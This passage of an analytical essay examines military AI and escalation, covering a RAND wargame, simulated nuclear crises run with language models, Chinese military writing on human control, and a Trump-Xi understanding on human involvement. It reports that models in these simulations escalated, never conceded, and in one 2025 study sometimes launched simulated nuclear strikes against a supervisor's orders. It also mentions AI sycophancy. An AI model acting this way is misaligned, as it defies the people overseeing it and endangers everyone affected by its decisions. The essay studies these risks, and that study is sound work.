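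RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the wargame. The published moves are stronger evidence that misunderstanding caused the escalation. The American players could not interpret an order that came from China's AI, and the attack that first killed people was a deliberate choice. RAND also warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Because this was a single game with no comparison game at human speed, it can suggest how escalation might happen but not how likely it is.

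The game also raises a problem for defenders of human control, because Japan and the United States, the more cautious side, were left reacting while China chose when to escalate. They relied mainly on human decisions and put machines at the front. RAND regards this as the least escalatory mix, because people can pause and losing a machine gives less reason to retaliate. China did roughly the opposite. How much China gained is uncertain, since its AI-directed blockade failed and its victory depended on when the game stopped.

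Other games give more encouraging results for uncrewed systems. An essay in War on the Rocks describes nearly identical crisis games in which some players learned that an enemy had shot down a drone and others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft. Players escalated less when the aircraft was a drone. This fits RAND's view that losing machines is easier to tolerate. The games did not test what happens when software also decides how to respond.

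### Escalation in minutes

Faster decisions make a rule that escalates much harder to stop, but they do not make every rule dangerous. Suppose software on each side answers every attack with one that is 20% larger, and each reply takes ten seconds. After 30 replies, or five minutes, the attacks are about 237 times their original size. If people took an hour over each reply, the same growth would take 30 hours, which would give the two sides time to talk. If each reply were 20% smaller, the exchange would die out at either speed. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no authority can order two hostile armed forces to pause.

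*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested how leading language models act in simulated nuclear crises. It scored their actions on a scale that ran up to 1,000, which represented strategic nuclear war. Actions above 450 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near the battlefield. All the models threatened to use nuclear weapons. Use was less common, and strategic nuclear war was rare. Claude's actions never scored above 850.

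GPT-5.2 twice reached 1,000, the score for strategic nuclear war, both times by accident. The simulation sometimes randomly escalated a chosen action to represent events that leaders do not control. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other, so even a margin of 275 points did not prevent an accidental strategic nuclear war.

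None of the models made even a symbolic concession when losing. The paper suggests that training may have taught them to escalate but not to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A staff that asks such a model for options when losing might therefore never see the concession that would end the crisis. Talbert raises a similar concern about options that never reach the commander.

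*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similar results. In one, every model tested escalated somewhat at first, although peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones. A 2025 study of 12 later models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger and that models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Developers have since released newer models, and simulated choices carry no real consequences. These experiments are better evidence of the risk of relying on a model's advice, or giving it authority, than of the risk of using it to sort imagery faster.

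### What China's armed forces say

China's public military writing favors human guidance of AI, although the usual reply to all these concerns is that a rival, which for the United States mostly means China, will accept the risks and win. On New Year's Eve 2024, *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), argued that AI should work alongside human decision-makers, "enhancing rather than replacing human agency," according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Under this approach, AI could analyze data, run simulations and help with planning, while human judgment guided it and preserved accountability.

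*PLA Daily* has kept to this position, repeatedly assigning final authority, and the responsibility for using it, to the human commander (Lim, 2026, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*). It has also warned about AI that endorses a user's errors (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). That warning makes most sense if a person still makes the decisions, because flattery from an AI is dangerous only if someone acts on it.

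Official statements also have a diplomatic purpose. In March 2026, a Chinese defense spokesman said that people must control all relevant weapon systems. He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), so China had an obvious interest in sounding more responsible than the United States.

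China's position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons is much more permissive. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* examines a 2022 Chinese working paper that would prohibit a weapon only if it meets all five of these criteria: it is lethal, is fully autonomous with no possibility of intervention, cannot be terminated, has indiscriminate effects, and evolves beyond human control. A lethal swarm that chose its own targets would not be banned if an operator could switch it off, even if the operator never did. China would still require "appropriate" human involvement in such weapons, which is about as flexible as the American standard. The Lieber Institute thinks this framing is closer to on-the-loop supervision than to approval of each target.

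Other Chinese sources show a strong interest in speed. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024 and found demand for decision-support systems, data fusion and better sensors, partly to make decisions faster. In a 2026 article in the journal *China Military Science*, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposed using algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate real-time decisions, according to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026). Another article in the same journal recommended that people and machines make decisions jointly, with algorithms helping commanders process information and develop plans.

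Zhu's proposal is the most direct sign here that some senior officers want to take people out of certain decisions. But it is one officer's article, and it does not establish whether "real-time decisions" include the use of lethal force or only tasks such as routing data. Buying decision-support software is also weak evidence of a plan to remove people, since the Pentagon buys it too. Lim reasonably doubts that the PLA can keep its promise about commanders as Xi Jinping pushes for more AI, but that doubt is not evidence of a policy to break the promise.

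China may also have difficulty making its systems reliable. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which defense experts describe obstacles to developing and using military AI. Chinese AI has improved greatly since then, but *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) still identifies integrating AI into operations as central to the PLA's plans, which include matching or exceeding American capabilities by mid-century. The Minab databases showed on the American side that good models do not guarantee good integration.

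### The November talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

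The broad version would require a person to take part in every engagement decision, while under the narrow one a general could order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. Even the broad version would not require a person to approve each engagement, since a supervisor on the loop is also "involved."

China's account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control," but it quotes no promise about weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

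Verification would be hard even with a signed agreement. Inspectors can count missile launchers, but a force can switch a weapon from waiting for approval to firing automatically by changing a setting. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* adds that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions. The understanding gives neither side much assurance about how the other would fight, but it may still help in a crisis if it gives each government a reason to ask the other whether a person ordered an attack.

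### Would a faster but less reliable force win?

If China or another rival removed people from most decisions and accepted more mistakes, that could be the right choice in a duel. Suppose two missile batteries have one shot each. The automated battery fires first, and if it misses, the slower one fires back and hits 90% of the time. If the first shot hits half the time, the automated battery wins 50% of the duels and the slower one wins 45%. If the first shot hits only 40% of the time, the slower battery wins 54%. The break-even point is about 47%, so a faster system can be much less accurate than its opponent and still win more often.

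A campaign is different because mistakes accumulate. Suppose the fast force makes 600 strikes a day and 70% hit the right target, while the slow force makes 200 and gets 90% right.

| | Right targets | Wrong targets |
|---|---|---|
| Fast force, ample munitions | 420 | 180 |
| Slow force | 180 | 20 |
| Fast force with munitions for 200 | 140 | 60 |

With ample munitions, the fast force does better than the slow one unless its loss from a wrong strike is more than 1.5 times its gain from a right one. The loss from wasting a cheap drone on a wrecked truck is far below that threshold, but the loss from hitting a neutral ship or the force's own aircraft may be far above it. When both forces have only 200 munitions a day, the fast one does worse regardless of the loss from a mistake. Removing people from the loop is therefore most promising for a rival with huge numbers of cheap weapons and few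 civilians, neutrals or friendly forces nearby.

The slower force can also reduce its opponent's accuracy. If decoys cut the share of the fast force's strikes that hit the right target from 70% to 40%, it would hit 240 right targets and 360 wrong ones. It would then do better than the slower force only if the harm from a wrong strike were less than about 18% of the gain from a right one. Talbert, citing open-source accounts, describes PLA exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery and misleading movements drew away one team's strikes. That team lost about half its forces while the real threats moved freely.

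Details of those exercises are sparse, but Talbert saw something similar on a small scale while playing the enemy in an American training exercise. His team's AI was scanning hotel cameras for a member of the opposing team, who lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The software ranked that camera below others with higher-confidence matches. The team didn't find the man until another sensor suggested that he had left and an analyst rewound the video and recognized his uneven walk.
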